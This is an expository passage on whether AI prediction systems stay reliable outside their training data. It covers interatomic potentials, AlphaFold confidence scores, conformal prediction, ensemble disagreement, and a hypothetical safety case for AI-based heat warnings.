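Universal potentials cover most of the periodic table, so developers can use them on materials that nobody has simulated before. In *Overcoming systematic softening in universal machine learning interatomic potentials by fine-tuning*, Deng, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested three of them, M3GNet, CHGNet and MACE-MP-0, and found that all three predicted materials to be too soft. Their training data came mostly from calculations in which atoms settle into their resting positions, so the data included few atoms far from those positions. An atom's energy is like a bowl with the resting position at the bottom, and the potentials learned a bowl that is too shallow. If its curvature is 20% too low, the force pulling the atom back is also 20% too low, and the atom vibrates about 11% too slowly.

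The team heated 1,000 crystals from outside the training data to 1,000 kelvin in simulation and compared the predicted forces with DFT. All three potentials tended to underestimate the forces for more than 90% of the crystals. They also underestimated most of the energy barriers that magnesium ions must cross to move through a crystal, with average errors of 0.30 to 0.49 electronvolts. By the standard rate formula, underestimating a barrier by 0.3 electronvolts makes the predicted hopping rate at room temperature about 100,000 times too high. A search for fast-conducting battery materials would favour the crystals whose barriers the potential had underestimated most.

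Because the errors mostly point in the same direction, they are fairly easy to reduce. Deng and colleagues found that a correction based on a single extra DFT calculation removed much of the softening. A larger and more varied training set may also help. Merchant and colleagues trained a potential only on the settling calculations from GNoME, and it still predicted DFT forces well in hot and melted materials.

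### Familiar and novel alloys

An October 2026 benchmark shows how far newer potentials have improved. Hart and Pursley (2026), in *How good are universal MLIPs for alloys?*, tested 14 potentials on 1.45 million ordered structures, nearly all of them alloys, from AFLOW, a DFT database that none of the potentials had trained on. For each potential, they called a structure familiar if the same crystal appeared in its training data and novel if it didn't. They counted a structure as stable if it was within 25 meV per atom of AFLOW's hull. Results for five of the potentials were:

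| Potential | Share of its "stable" structures that were stable | Share of stable structures it found | Extra error on novel structures, meV per atom |
|---|---|---|---|
| eqV2 | 91% | 94% | 5.3 |
| UMA | 84% | 91% | 7.9 |
| eSEN | 85% | 95% | 11.6 |
| MACE-MPA | 77% | 92% | 15.6 |
| CHGNet | 31% | 84% | 78 |

CHGNet found most of the stable structures, but more than two-thirds of those it labelled stable were unstable. This is an example of the base-rate problem. If about 2% of the structures are stable, a model can produce this result by mislabelling just 4% of the unstable ones.

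The first three potentials in the table trained on OMat24, a set of 118 million structures. All eight potentials trained on it had average errors of 16–29 meV per atom on familiar structures and 5–12 meV per atom higher on novel ones. Novel structures tend to be further above the hull, where every potential is less accurate. When Hart and Pursley compared structures at similar distances from the hull and with the same number of elements, a gap of 4–11 meV per atom remained. Within 100 meV per atom of the hull, where most useful candidates lie, errors were only 0.5–3 meV per atom higher on novel structures.

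The potentials trained on the most data also had the lowest errors on novel structures, so memorisation doesn't explain their lead. Hart and Pursley tested this more directly with compounds found in only one of the training databases, Alexandria. Potentials trained on Alexandria had no detectable advantage on these compounds over potentials that weren't trained on them, and any advantage was probably below 1 meV per atom. But almost every "novel" structure was chemically close to something in the training data, and Hart and Pursley consider a test on truly unfamiliar materials nearly impossible to construct.

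Some newer potentials also show little softness, at least for small deformations. CHGNet's predictions of shear stiffness, a material's resistance to a change of shape, were typically 0.48 times the DFT value, and M3GNet's were 0.71 times. Four newer potentials were within 3% of DFT. The comparison doesn't cover the high barriers that ions cross, so it can't show that the battery problem is solved.

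The benchmark's reference has errors of its own. Alexandria and AFLOW both use PBE, but their energies for the same crystal typically differ by about 6 meV per atom, and the average difference is 16 meV per atom because a few crystals have much larger gaps. After an adjustment for the databases' different definitions of pure-element energies, eqV2's energies were closer to AFLOW's than Alexandria's were. eqV2 may just match AFLOW's settings more closely, so this doesn't show that it is more accurate than DFT.

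Hart and Pursley also found 10,861 structures for which the potentials closely agreed with each other but were far from AFLOW, even after a similar adjustment. Alexandria contained 3,794 of these, and in 83% of them its value supported the potentials, so AFLOW was probably wrong. In the other 17%, the two databases agreed and the potentials made the same mistake. These comparisons would not reveal errors in PBE itself, because all the databases rely on it.

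## Whether a system's own confidence marks its limits

A biologist with an orphan protein or a chemist with a new alloy has no reference to check a prediction against. If a model's confidence scores reliably flagged the predictions likely to be wrong, people could discard those and safely use the rest, even on cases unlike the ones it was tested on. But the scores' reliability on such cases is also unverified, because developers mostly test confidence scores on the same kinds of cases as the predictions. A score that works well on CASP-like proteins may work badly on others.

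### How pLDDT is trained

AlphaFold 2 represents each residue with a list of 384 numbers. According to *Characterizing the fragmentation of AlphaFold predictions*, a separate part of the network, called a head, uses those numbers to estimate the residue's lDDT. During training, the developers calculated the true lDDT from the experimental structure and adjusted the head to bring its estimates closer to it. A new sequence has no experimental structure, so the head estimates lDDT from the 384 numbers alone.

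pLDDT is therefore a prediction too, with its own training data and its own scored regime. The head learned only from residues that experimenters had located, which leaves out most disordered regions (though low pLDDT turned out to be a good sign of disorder anyway). AlphaFold 2's pLDDT also covers only the central carbon atom of each residue, and like lDDT it measures local accuracy, so a wrong hinge angle hardly affects it.

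*Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* reports that AlphaFold's pLDDT is well calibrated, based on a test of 10,215 recent protein chains held out from training. But calibration is an average over the test's mix of cases. Suppose AlphaFold gives a pLDDT of 80 to a group of residues. 95% of them come from familiar proteins and have a true lDDT of 81, and the other 5% come from unfamiliar proteins and have a true lDDT of 61. The group's average is 80, so the score looks perfectly calibrated even though it is 19 points too high for the unfamiliar proteins.

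### Errors at very high confidence

Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, compared AlphaFold 2's predictions with recent crystal structures. They overlaid each prediction on the experimental structure and measured how far each residue's central carbon was from its true position:

| pLDDT | Median error, ångströms | Share of residues wrong by more than 2 ångströms |
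|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 0.6 | 10% |
| 80–90 | 1.1 | 22% |
| 70–80 | 1.5 | 33% |
| Below 70 | 3.5 | 77% |

Some of this is natural variation, because the same protein can take slightly different shapes in different crystals. When the researchers compared pairs of structures of the same protein from different crystals, the median difference was 0.3 ångströms, and 5% of residues differed by more than 2 ångströms.

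The table shows that pLDDT carries a lot of information, but it is a poor filter for large errors. About 86% of the residues had a pLDDT above 90, so by these figures about two-thirds of all errors over 2 ångströms were in that group. Discarding every residue below 90 would have removed only about a third of the large errors, along with 11% of the accurate residues. A cutoff of 70 would have removed about 12% of the large errors and almost no accurate residues. (The sample was unusually easy in this respect. Only 36% of residues in human proteins have a pLDDT above 90.)

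Many of these errors are of a kind that pLDDT isn't meant to measure. When Terwilliger and colleagues smoothly bent each prediction towards the experimental structure, the median deviation fell from 1.0 to 0.4 ångströms, which means that much of the typical error was distortion over long distances.

AlphaFold 2's pLDDT also doesn't measure side chains, the parts that distinguish one amino acid from another. Among residues with a pLDDT of at least 70, 20% of side chains differed substantially from the experimental structure, and 7% of all side chains clearly conflicted with the X-ray data. The corresponding figures for pairs of crystal structures were 6% and 2%. AlphaFold's developers had published similar estimates of side-chain errors. A drug developer who takes a high pLDDT as evidence that the side chains in a binding pocket are correct is using the score for something it doesn't measure.

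### Confidence on unfamiliar proteins

AlphaFold's confidence falls as proteins become less familiar. *The structural coverage of the human proteome before and after AlphaFold* reports a confidence score (pLDDT) above 90 for 72% of human residues in regions whose sequence is more than 95% identical to that of a known structure, and for 52% of residues where the match is 20–50%. To mark the system's limits, confidence would have to fall as far as accuracy does.

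One way to test a confidence score is to apply the same cutoff to familiar and unfamiliar proteins. *When can AlphaFold predict the oligomeric states of proteins?* compared predictions of how many copies of a protein join together for about 500 proteins that resembled a structure in the training data and about 500 that didn't. At several cutoffs of pLDDT, AlphaFold's confidence score, it found lower accuracy for the unfamiliar proteins. pLDDT isn't meant to estimate the number of copies, so the result is more a reason for caution in using the score than evidence of a fault in it.

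AlphaFold 3 estimates its own local accuracy better than AlphaFold 2 does, according to *Model Quality Assessment for CASP16*. *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance* (Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick, 2026) tested AlphaFold 3's overall confidence score on 100 proteins and complexes whose sequences were unlike any in its training data. The score was still informative, with a correlation with true accuracy of 0.59 for single chains and 0.72 for complexes.

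AlphaFold's confidence score was much less useful for choosing among candidates for the same protein. AlphaFold normally produces five structures and ranks them by confidence. AlphaFold 3 ranked the most accurate one first only about 25% of the time, compared with 20% for a random choice. For AlphaFold 2, the figure was at most 35%. A wrong choice usually lowered overall similarity by only about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the largest drop was 0.17. On a similar scale for how well the chains of a complex fit together, some drops exceeded 0.40. *Evaluating deep learning based structure prediction methods on antibody–antigen complexes* also found that generating more candidates made a good one more likely, but that identifying it remained a bottleneck.

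Feldman and colleagues found that AlphaFold 3's confidence scores were higher when its training data contained a similar structure, which they take as a sign that the scores partly measure familiarity. People who use a model on unfamiliar cases want its confidence to drop there, so this isn't necessarily a fault.

The mutation experiment is more worrying. It replaced residues with chemically unsuitable ones, mostly near the middle of the chain, where the replacements should do the most damage. With 20% of residues replaced, AlphaFold 3's average confidence score was still 0.62, above the usual threshold of 0.6 for a confident prediction. Many of these proteins would probably not fold properly, but nobody has made them to check. The alignment still contained the protein's natural relatives, which may also have kept the score high. The result matters most for protein design, where software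 proposes sequences that never evolved.

Low confidence can be misleading as well. *Improving deep learning protein monomer and complex structure prediction using DeepMSA2* examined 48 human proteins for which AlphaFold 2 had produced no high-confidence structure. DMFold, a predictor that uses larger alignments, got the fold right for 85% of those with a confidence score (pLDDT) of at least 70 and 76% of those below 70. The sample is small, but in this group the cutoff did little to separate correct folds from incorrect ones.

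### Margins of error from past errors

Conformal prediction attaches a margin of error to each prediction based on the model's past errors, so the model doesn't need to estimate its own accuracy. Suppose a developer has a model that predicts melting points and measures its error on 99 alloys that weren't used to train it, called calibration cases. If the intervals are meant to contain the true melting point 90% of the time, the margin is the 90th smallest of the 99 errors. If that error is 40 degrees and the model predicts 1,000°C for a new alloy, the interval runs from 960 to 1,040°C.

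The new alloy's error makes 100 errors in all. If it is equally likely to have any rank among them, it has a 90% chance of being one of the 90 smallest, and in that case the interval contains the true melting point. In general, with $n$ calibration errors and a permitted failure rate of $\alpha$, the margin is the $k$th smallest error, where

$$k=\lceil(1-\alpha)(n+1)\rceil$$

and the brackets mean rounding up. The model can be as bad as you like, since a bad model just gets a wide margin.

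The main assumption is that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change the probabilities. An alloy drawn at random from the same source as the other 99 satisfies this, but one the developer picked because the model scored it highest out of a million does not.

Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee covers only the average across cases. If 5% of cases belong to a rare type, a 90% interval can miss every one of them and still meet its guarantee by covering about 95% of the rest. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, note that guaranteeing 90% coverage for every individual input, whatever the data look like, is far too strong a requirement.

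### Correcting the margin for a new mix of cases

Tibshirani and colleagues adapted the method to a change in the mix of cases. They weight each case by the ratio used earlier to reweight test scores, $w$, which is how common its type is in use divided by how common it is in calibration. Each calibration error then gets a share of the total weight:

$$p_i=\frac{w_i}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}w_j+w_{\text{new}}}$$

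The new case also gets a share, with $w_{\text{new}}$ as the numerator. Its error is unknown, so the method treats it as infinite. The method then adds up the shares in order from smallest error to largest, and the margin is the error at which the total first reaches 90%.

With 99 calibration cases that all have a weight of 1, the result depends on the weight of the new case:

| Weight of the new case | Margin of error |
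|---|---|
| 1 | 90th smallest error |
| 5 | 94th smallest error |
| 11 | Largest error |
| More than 11 | Infinite |

The limit is 11 because the new case's share of the total weight is $w/(99+w)$, which exceeds 10% when $w$ is greater than 11. The 99 known errors then make up less than 90% of the weight, so no finite margin can reach the target.

An infinite interval is the right answer here. If a type of case is more than 11 times as common in use as in calibration, the 99 calibration cases may well include no example of it, and any finite margin would depend on a guess about errors nobody has measured. But an infinite interval is of little use to a biologist, who learns only that the data can't support a 90% claim, not whether the predicted structure is good or bad. More calibration data can help, since 999 cases would raise the limit from 11 to 111, but not if the type can never appear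 in calibration.

The method also requires the ratio, which is hard to know for a new fold or a warmer climate. Tibshirani and colleagues tested the correction on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections. Ordinary 90% intervals contained the true value 90.2% of the time on the original mix of cases but only 82.2% on a deliberately altered one. Coverage on the altered mix rose to 90.8% with the known ratio, and to 91.0% when they estimated the ratio by training a classifier to tell the new inputs from the old.

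That is a good result, but each input had only five numbers. With a protein sequence or a global weather map, a classifier might separate new inputs from old ones almost perfectly, which would make many weights infinite. Even in the wing data, one type of classifier classified 2% of cases with complete certainty. The researchers limited its probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99, which caps the weight at 99. The cap was harmless there because the original data covered the new mix, but elsewhere it could turn an infinite interval into a finite one that the data don't justify.

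Uneven weights also make the margin less dependable, because a few cases dominate it. A common rule of thumb for the effective number of calibration cases is

$$\hat n=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

If 90 cases have a weight of 1 and nine have a weight of 10, the 99 cases are worth about 33 equally weighted ones.

Finally, the correction assumes that the same input has the same range of answers in both settings. If a weather model's inputs omit carbon dioxide, identical inputs could lead to different weather in two climates, and reweighting the inputs would not correct for that.

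### Detectors and their false alarms

Detecting that an input is unfamiliar is easier than estimating the size of the error. One approach is to measure how far a new case is from the training data, but the most informative measures may be unavailable when they are needed. In Runs N' Poses, similarity to the training data predicted co-folding errors well, but calculating it required the ligand's true position, which is what the user wants to predict. In the antibody study, success depended on similarity of structure, not sequence, though some familiar complexes still failed and some unfamiliar ones succeeded.

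Orr and Bateman (2026), in *Folding the unfoldable 2*, give detection rates for an extreme kind of unfamiliar input. Spurious proteins are sequences that gene-finding software has wrongly listed as proteins, so they have no real structure to predict. The researchers trained classifiers to detect them from the length of the sequence and two confidence scores, pLDDT and an estimate of how accurate the overall shape is. They then measured the share of spurious proteins each classifier could catch without flagging any real ones:

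| Source of the confidence scores | Half of the test set spurious | 2% of the test set spurious |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | 78% | 46% |
| AlphaFold 3 | 77% | 27% |
| ESMFold | 92% | 6% |

ESMFold is a structure predictor that uses a protein language model instead of an alignment. The second test set is closer to real databases. The classifiers were the same for both sets, but the second had 4,900 real proteins instead of 300. With so many, a few will look spurious by chance, and the threshold for calling a protein spurious has to be strict enough to avoid flagging any of them. The 27% for AlphaFold 3 may be low by chance, since repeated smaller samples averaged 47%, though each of those contained only 980 real proteins.

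At the standard threshold, the AlphaFold 3 classifier labelled only 62.6% of the second set correctly. Just 100 of the 5,000 proteins were spurious, so nearly all of the mistakes must have been false alarms, meaning real proteins flagged as spurious. The false-alarm rate was therefore 36–38%, and at most about 5% of the flagged proteins were spurious.

Orr and Bateman also ran a version of the AlphaFold 2 classifier on a public database of AlphaFold predictions, using a threshold that had produced no false alarms on the second test set. Among entries reviewed by human curators, it flagged 105 bacterial proteins. At least 20 were probably real, 37 were probably spurious, and the evidence on the rest was inconclusive. A detector's test score can therefore also fail to carry over to new data. The classifier is still useful for narrowing a search. In a sample of the unreviewed entries it flagged,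 about 20% were probably spurious, compared with an estimated 1–2% of all unreviewed entries.

### Why models can be wrong together

Disagreement among models is another common warning sign. If two models give different melting points for the same alloy, at least one of them is wrong. Even retrained copies of one model can disagree, as the image classifiers did on pixelated photographs.

Agreement is much weaker evidence, because models trained on the same data can share an error. Suppose each of $m$ models has an error made up of a shared part $b$ and an independent part with standard deviation $\sigma$. The mean squared error of their average is

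$$b^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{m}$$

The disagreement among the models depends only on the size of their independent errors. If five models share an error of 5 degrees and have independent errors of about half a degree, their predictions will be close together and all about 5 degrees off. Adding more models of the same kind to the average reduces only the independent part of the error.

When weather models were trained without strong cyclones, all of their forecasts for Hurricane Lee missed its rapid strengthening. Each model had the same gap in its training data, so retraining with a different random seed couldn't reveal the problem.

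Varying the starting state mainly shows how sensitive a forecast is to its input. Almeida and colleagues compared four ways of doing this, from random noise to disturbances chosen because the model amplifies them. The ensembles' skill depended less on the method than on the model. Comparing different models is therefore more informative, though they may share training data.

AlphaFold 2, AlphaFold 3 and ESMFold have quite different designs, but Orr and Bateman found that all three gave higher pLDDT confidence scores to short spurious proteins than to spurious proteins in general. For spurious proteins of up to 50 residues, the averages were 71, 81 and 56 respectively. ESMFold's average still counts as low confidence, so the models only partly shared this weakness. Short chains have fewer possible shapes, which may make their local geometry easy to predict whether or not the protein exists.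 For sequences longer than 100 residues, all three models usually gave real proteins higher scores than spurious ones.

Feldman and colleagues recommend checking AlphaFold 3's predictions against ESMFold's when designing proteins. ESMFold's predictions changed much more than AlphaFold 3's when 20–40% of the residues were replaced, so the comparison could flag some doubtful designs. But both systems were trained on structures in the Protein Data Bank, and nobody has established which is right about the mutated proteins.

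Checks based on physical rules don't depend on a predictor's training data, but they can still miss its errors. Sarti and Cazals checked AlphaFold 2's predicted structures of human proteins with two standard programs that look for unusual bond angles. The programs flagged few structures, mostly disordered ones, and missed the long false helices, whose local geometry is normal. A third program, which measures how tightly atoms are packed, gave low scores to the false helices but also to correctly predicted disordered regions.

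## The unverified claims a safety case must add

A weather service has to issue heat warnings without waiting for a perfect confidence score. If it wants to base them on an AI ensemble, it has to explain why that is safe enough, including the parts of the argument that no score supports. The safety case below is invented, but most of its evidence comes from real systems.

### A safety case for heat warnings

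Suppose a national weather service warns a district two days ahead whenever at least 20% of the forecasts in an AI ensemble reach 35°C there. It chose 20% because acting on a warning costs one unit and prevents a loss of five units if dangerous heat occurs, so acting saves more than it costs on average when the chance of such heat exceeds 20%.

The top claim is that in summer 2027, each dangerous heatwave in the country's lowland districts will have at least a 95% chance of a warning two days ahead, and at most half of the warnings will be false alarms. It has to limit both kinds of error, since a service could avoid every miss by warning every day. The claim depends on several steps:

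| Step | Evidence so far | What could test it |
|---|---|---|
| The ensemble gave accurate probabilities of dangerous heat in past summers | Scores against weather stations | More summers, counting every day |
| Those summers had enough separate heatwaves | Scores, but on few events | A count of heatwaves, not of days or stations |
| Next summer's heatwaves will resemble them | No direct score | Retraining without the hottest events |
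| The live system is the same as the tested one | Records of versions and inputs | Repeating the tests after every upgrade |
| A fallback catches what the ensemble misses | Few scores for both systems together | A count of heatwaves that both missed |
| Station temperatures reflect the danger to people | Health records, outside the forecast scores | Comparison with hospital admissions |
| People receive the warnings and act on them | None from the forecast scores | Surveys and drills |

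The first step has good support. ECMWF began running an AI ensemble called AIFS ENS daily on 1 July 2025. ECMWF (2025) reported that the 51-forecast ensemble beat leading physics-based models on many measures, with gains of up to 20%, including for surface temperature. According to ECMWF's guide for forecasters, *Machine Learning Process for AIFS ENS*, the ensemble generally beats physics-based forecasts on temperature extremes but underestimates the strength of some windstorms. Other AI ensembles predicted the record heat measured at weather stations in 2022 better than IFS-ENS, ECMWF's physics-based ensemble.

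Warning of a heatwave is also easier than forecasting how far it will break a record. If forecasts are all around 38°C for a day that reaches 41°C, they are 3 degrees too low but still trigger a warning set at 35°C. They would not trigger a more severe warning set at 40°C.

The small number of heatwaves is a bigger problem. According to upgrade notes from ECMWF (2026), the version of AIFS ENS in use since May 2026 was trained on data up to 2024, so only the summers of 2025 and 2026 are available to test it on data outside its training set. In a country with three dangerous heatwaves a year, that makes six. Even if the ensemble predicted all six, its true miss rate could be as high as 39%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 5% would take 59 independent heatwaves without a miss, or about 20 years of them. The service can add heatwaves from other countries, but only if it assumes the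 ensemble works as well at home as abroad.

### Will new heatwaves resemble scored ones?

The service could argue that next summer's heatwaves will be similar to those its ensemble has been scored on. Some evidence supports relying on similar events from other places. FourCastNet forecast strong cyclones in one ocean after training on strong cyclones elsewhere, and when Britain had its first 40°C day, the training data already included such days in Spain. The service could test the claim more directly by retraining a copy of its ensemble without the region's hottest heatwaves and checking whether the copy still forecasts them.

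A heatwave with an unfamiliar cause, such as a new combination of dry soil, a warm sea and still air, could defeat the claim even if it broke no record.

Chemical regulators have long asked for an explicit version of the resemblance claim when they use models that predict a chemical's toxicity, or another property, from its molecular structure. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's *Principles for the Validation, for Regulatory Purposes, of (Quantitative) Structure-Activity Relationship Models* (2004) lists five things that developers should supply with such a model. One is a defined domain of applicability, the range of chemicals for which the model should give reliable predictions. The others are a defined property to predict, an unambiguous algorithm, suitable measures of accuracy and, if possible, an explanation of the mechanism.

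A valid model can still give an invalid result, so OECD (2023) added principles for individual predictions. An assessor checks that the input is correct, the substance is within the model's domain, the prediction is reliable and the result suits its purpose. Suppose chemists developed a model from alcohols with one to ten carbon atoms. An alcohol with 14 carbon atoms would be outside that range, and an assessor would have reason to reject the model's prediction for it, however well the model scored on the shorter alcohols.

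Defining the domain in which a model's predictions can be trusted is good practice, but it depends on choosing features that are related to the error. When Boltz-1x predicted how drugs bind to unfamiliar receptors, neither the receptor's sequence nor the drug's chemistry showed which predictions to distrust. A chemist can order a laboratory test for a substance outside the domain, but a weather service must decide whether to issue a warning even when conditions fall outside its model's domain.

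### Has the model learned the mechanism?

Resemblance would matter less if the ensemble had learned how heat builds up. When soil dries out, less of the sun's energy goes into evaporating water and more goes into heating the air. The current AIFS ENS takes soil moisture as an input, so a weather service could dry out the soil in the starting state and check whether the forecast warms about as much as a physics-based forecast given the same change.

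A forecast that didn't warm would be strong evidence against the claim, but one that did would support it only weakly, because the test covers one mechanism and uses another model as its reference. Experiments like this, or the one that revealed a wrong methane effect in a climate emulator, are better at finding a missing mechanism than at showing that a model has learned the right one.

Even a correct mechanism doesn't guarantee accurate numbers. An ensemble could warm over dry soil, as it should, but by half the right amount.

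### Will the ensemble flag unfamiliar heat?

A wide range of forecasts in an ensemble can indicate uncertainty. ECMWF trains its AIFS ENS network with random noise and a version of the CRPS so that it learns how much its forecasts should differ. It learns this spread from past weather, so its spread in an unfamiliar heatwave is also a prediction outside the conditions on which it was scored.

ECMWF describes the spread of AIFS ENS, averaged over many cases, as slightly too wide. The American weather agency NOAA has its own AI ensemble. WeatherNation's *NOAA Deploys New Generation Of AI-Driven Global Weather Models* reports that this ensemble's overall skill is comparable to that of the agency's physics-based ensemble, but that its developers are still improving the range of outcomes it produces.

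A weather service could test the claim by retraining a copy of the model with heatwaves left out of the training data, then checking whether the spread widens when the copy forecasts them. One discouraging result for the claim is that FourCastNet's forecasts for Hurricane Lee were uniformly weak after it was trained without strong cyclones. A flag also has to lead to some action, such as a forecaster comparing the ensemble with another model.

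### Physics-based forecasts as a fallback

ECMWF already runs its AI and physics-based ensembles side by side, calls them complementary and lets users choose between them. The AI ensemble has a grid spacing of about 31 kilometres, compared with 9 for the physics-based one. ECMWF still considers the physics-based ensemble indispensable for fine detail and for the links between air, land and sea. Kocsis and Baran (2026) call it the gold standard in weather prediction.

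The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology's press release on the April study of weather records, *Physics-based Weather Models More Reliable Than AI for Extreme Events* (2026), also recommends using both AI and physics-based models. It warns that underestimated extremes could lead to late or missing warnings. The study didn't test AI ensembles, but the advice doesn't depend on which system is better. A second forecast can help even if it is worse on average, as long as it makes different mistakes.

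Suppose the AI ensemble misses 10% of heatwaves and the physics-based ensemble misses 20%. If the misses are independent, 2% of heatwaves are missed by both. If the physics-based ensemble misses every heatwave that the AI ensemble misses, that figure is 10%, and the fallback catches none of the AI ensemble's misses. Six heatwaves are far too few to tell these possibilities apart.

The misses may not be independent, because both ensembles start from ECMWF's estimate of the current weather. If the soil in that estimate is too wet, both may forecast too little heat. The AI ensemble also trained on such estimates. Butler and Finelli (1993) raised a similar objection to running several separately written versions of a program. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, they argued that experiments could not establish that the versions fail independently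 at the very low failure rates required.

A service that warns whenever either ensemble reaches the threshold also adds false alarms. If one ensemble produces five a year and the other eight, the service will issue between eight and 13, depending on how many they share.

The service therefore needs separate records of misses and false alarms. If two days in a 100-day summer are dangerous, a service that never issues a warning is right on 98% of days but misses both dangerous ones. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies the same problem in a safety monitor for self-driving cars, which either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. Its illustrative log has 50,000 decisions, with two misses and two false alarms. If the log recorded only "four errors", the number of misses could be anything from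 zero to four. The paper shows that reliability estimates from such coarse records can be dangerously optimistic even when an assessor tries to use the records cautiously.

If a car's monitor brakes and no crash follows, the safe outcome doesn't show that braking was necessary, so an assessor also has to work out what would have happened without it. Heat forecasts mostly avoid this problem because a warning doesn't change the temperature, and the service can score it directly. But a warning may well change how many people die, so a low death toll doesn't show that it was a false alarm.

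### Will use stay within the stated limits?

The service can control some of the conditions in its safety case by restricting the ensemble to lowland districts, fixing the lead time and keeping the same version all summer. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) states the last condition explicitly for self-driving cars: test results support a reliability claim only for the software version that produced them.

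An upgrade to another system can break these limits without any change to the AI model. In 2026, ECMWF prepared a new version of its physics-based system that produced more accurate starting states. But according to ECMWF slides (2026), the new states made AIFS forecasts significantly worse, and the forecasts recovered only after AIFS was trained further on those states. ECMWF found the problem before the switch and upgraded both systems on the same day, 12 May. A safety case that required only "input data at least as good as before" would have missed the problem.

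Frequent upgrades also keep the test record short. ECMWF trained the new AIFS ENS on an extra year of data and has tentatively scheduled another version for late 2026. A service can rerun each new version on past summers, but any summers the developers have added to the training data no longer test the model on unseen weather. The number of heatwaves left for testing may therefore never grow much beyond a handful.

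Users can also use a forecast for a new purpose. For example, ECMWF's single AI forecast now feeds into European flood forecasts. A safety case for heat warnings doesn't cover that use, because flood forecasts depend on rainfall and have their own scores.

This boundary is central to the US Food and Drug Administration's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence To Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), a draft guidance for companies that submit evidence about drugs. The agency defines credibility as trust in a model's performance for a particular context of use, meaning how the company uses the model to address a specific question. The company defines the question and the context, assesses the risk, plans and carries out the tests, documents the results, and decides whether the model is adequate for that context. The guidance also covers maintaining credibility as a model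 or its inputs change.

Under this approach, a company that uses a model to choose which patients need extra monitoring has to justify that use, even if the same model has a good record of choosing compounds for the laboratory. But the guidance isn't binding, and in March 2026 the FDA's page still marked it as a draft, not for implementation.

Stated limits work best when people can choose not to use a system outside them. But no one controls whether the weather exceeds a forecasting system's limits, and when it does, the weather service needs another way to decide whether to issue a warning.

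### Checking every output before use

People can avoid most claims about extrapolation by checking each output before acting on it. Suppose an independent check passes 95% of correct outputs and 2% of wrong ones. However bad the model is, at most 2% of all its outputs can be wrong and still pass.

The quality of the outputs that pass does depend on the model. If half of the model's outputs are wrong, about 2% of those that pass are wrong. If 92% are wrong, as in the earlier search for stable materials, about 20% of those that pass are wrong. A developer can estimate the share of passing outputs that are wrong from how many outputs pass, without knowing how the model performs on new cases in general, but the check must still work on those cases.

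Predicted protein structures can be checked by experiment before they affect patients. A drug company can use an AlphaFold prediction to plan its work, then determine the structure of the protein with the drug attached by experiment before relying on the drug's position. If the prediction was wrong, the company loses time and money, but no patient takes a drug because of it. Similarly, a chemist can make a predicted material and measure its properties before relying on the prediction.

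The check can also go wrong, as the dispute over the A-Lab's X-ray patterns showed. A reliable check must be able to reject the prediction in favour of an alternative, such as a known compound. Even a perfect check of the candidates a model selected can't reveal the ones it wrongly rejected. Those misses matter little to a company that needs one new material, but they matter a lot to a regulator that needs to find every toxic chemical.

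A prediction can't be checked against the outcome in time if people must act before the outcome is known. For example, temperature readings can confirm a heat warning issued two days ahead only when the heat arrives, which is too late for people to prepare. The weather service can still compare yesterday's forecast with this morning's temperatures and revise the warning if the ensemble is running too cool. This may catch an error that has already begun to show, but it could miss one caused by a sudden change tomorrow.

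### How much testing can prove

For some systems, even large numbers of checked outputs can't support the reliability that people want. Butler and Finelli considered flight software with a permitted failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour mission. The average time to a failure would be

$$\frac{10\ \text{hours}}{10^{-9}}=10^{10}\ \text{hours}\approx 1.14\ \text{million years}$$

With 10,000 copies running at once, testers would still wait 114 years, on average, to see a single failure.

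They allow an exception for slow systems that testers can run quickly. If such a system handled one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second, testing it to the same reliability target would take about 1.3 years. This exception doesn't help with heat warnings. AIFS ENS takes less than a minute to run, but the service can score it only on heatwaves that have already happened.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion about software in the most critical roles. Their later review, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011), describes the options as using such a system with limited confidence, not using it, or openly accepting a less strict requirement. It rejects the idea that they had set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. Simulation had made much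 longer tests possible by then, but they warned that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the answers used to judge the tests are right. The false warm spells in ERA5 over Ethiopia are an example of such errors in weather data.

Evidence from before the tests can reduce the amount of testing. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, calculated how far a self-driving car must go without a fatal accident to support the claim that it is at least as safe as a human driver. They took the human rate as about 1.09 fatal accidents per 100 million miles and assumed that the developers had aimed for a rate 100 times lower. Their method looks for the least favourable assumptions that fit what the assessor already believes. For tests without a fatality, the result is approximately

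$$\frac{c}{1-c}=\frac{\theta}{1-\theta}\,e^{(p-\varepsilon)n}$$

where $\theta$ is the assessor's confidence, before the tests, that the car meets the developers' target $\varepsilon$, $c$ is the confidence afterwards that its rate is no higher than the human rate $p$, and $n$ is the number of miles.

An assessor who starts with 90% confidence has odds of 9 to 1 and needs 19 to 1 to reach 95%. The tests have to roughly double the odds, which takes 69 million miles of testing. An assessor who starts with 10% confidence has odds of 1 to 9, so the tests have to multiply them by 171, which takes 476 million miles. The standard calculation, which uses no prior evidence, requires 275 million miles.

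Zhao and colleagues also calculated how much more testing the car would need if it moved to a new city after 69 million safe miles. It needs none if the assessor is certain that the new city is no more dangerous, about 19 million more miles if the assessor is 99% confident, and about 170 million if the assessor is 80% confident. Even modest doubt adds many miles of testing because the old miles can't rule out that the new city is more dangerous.

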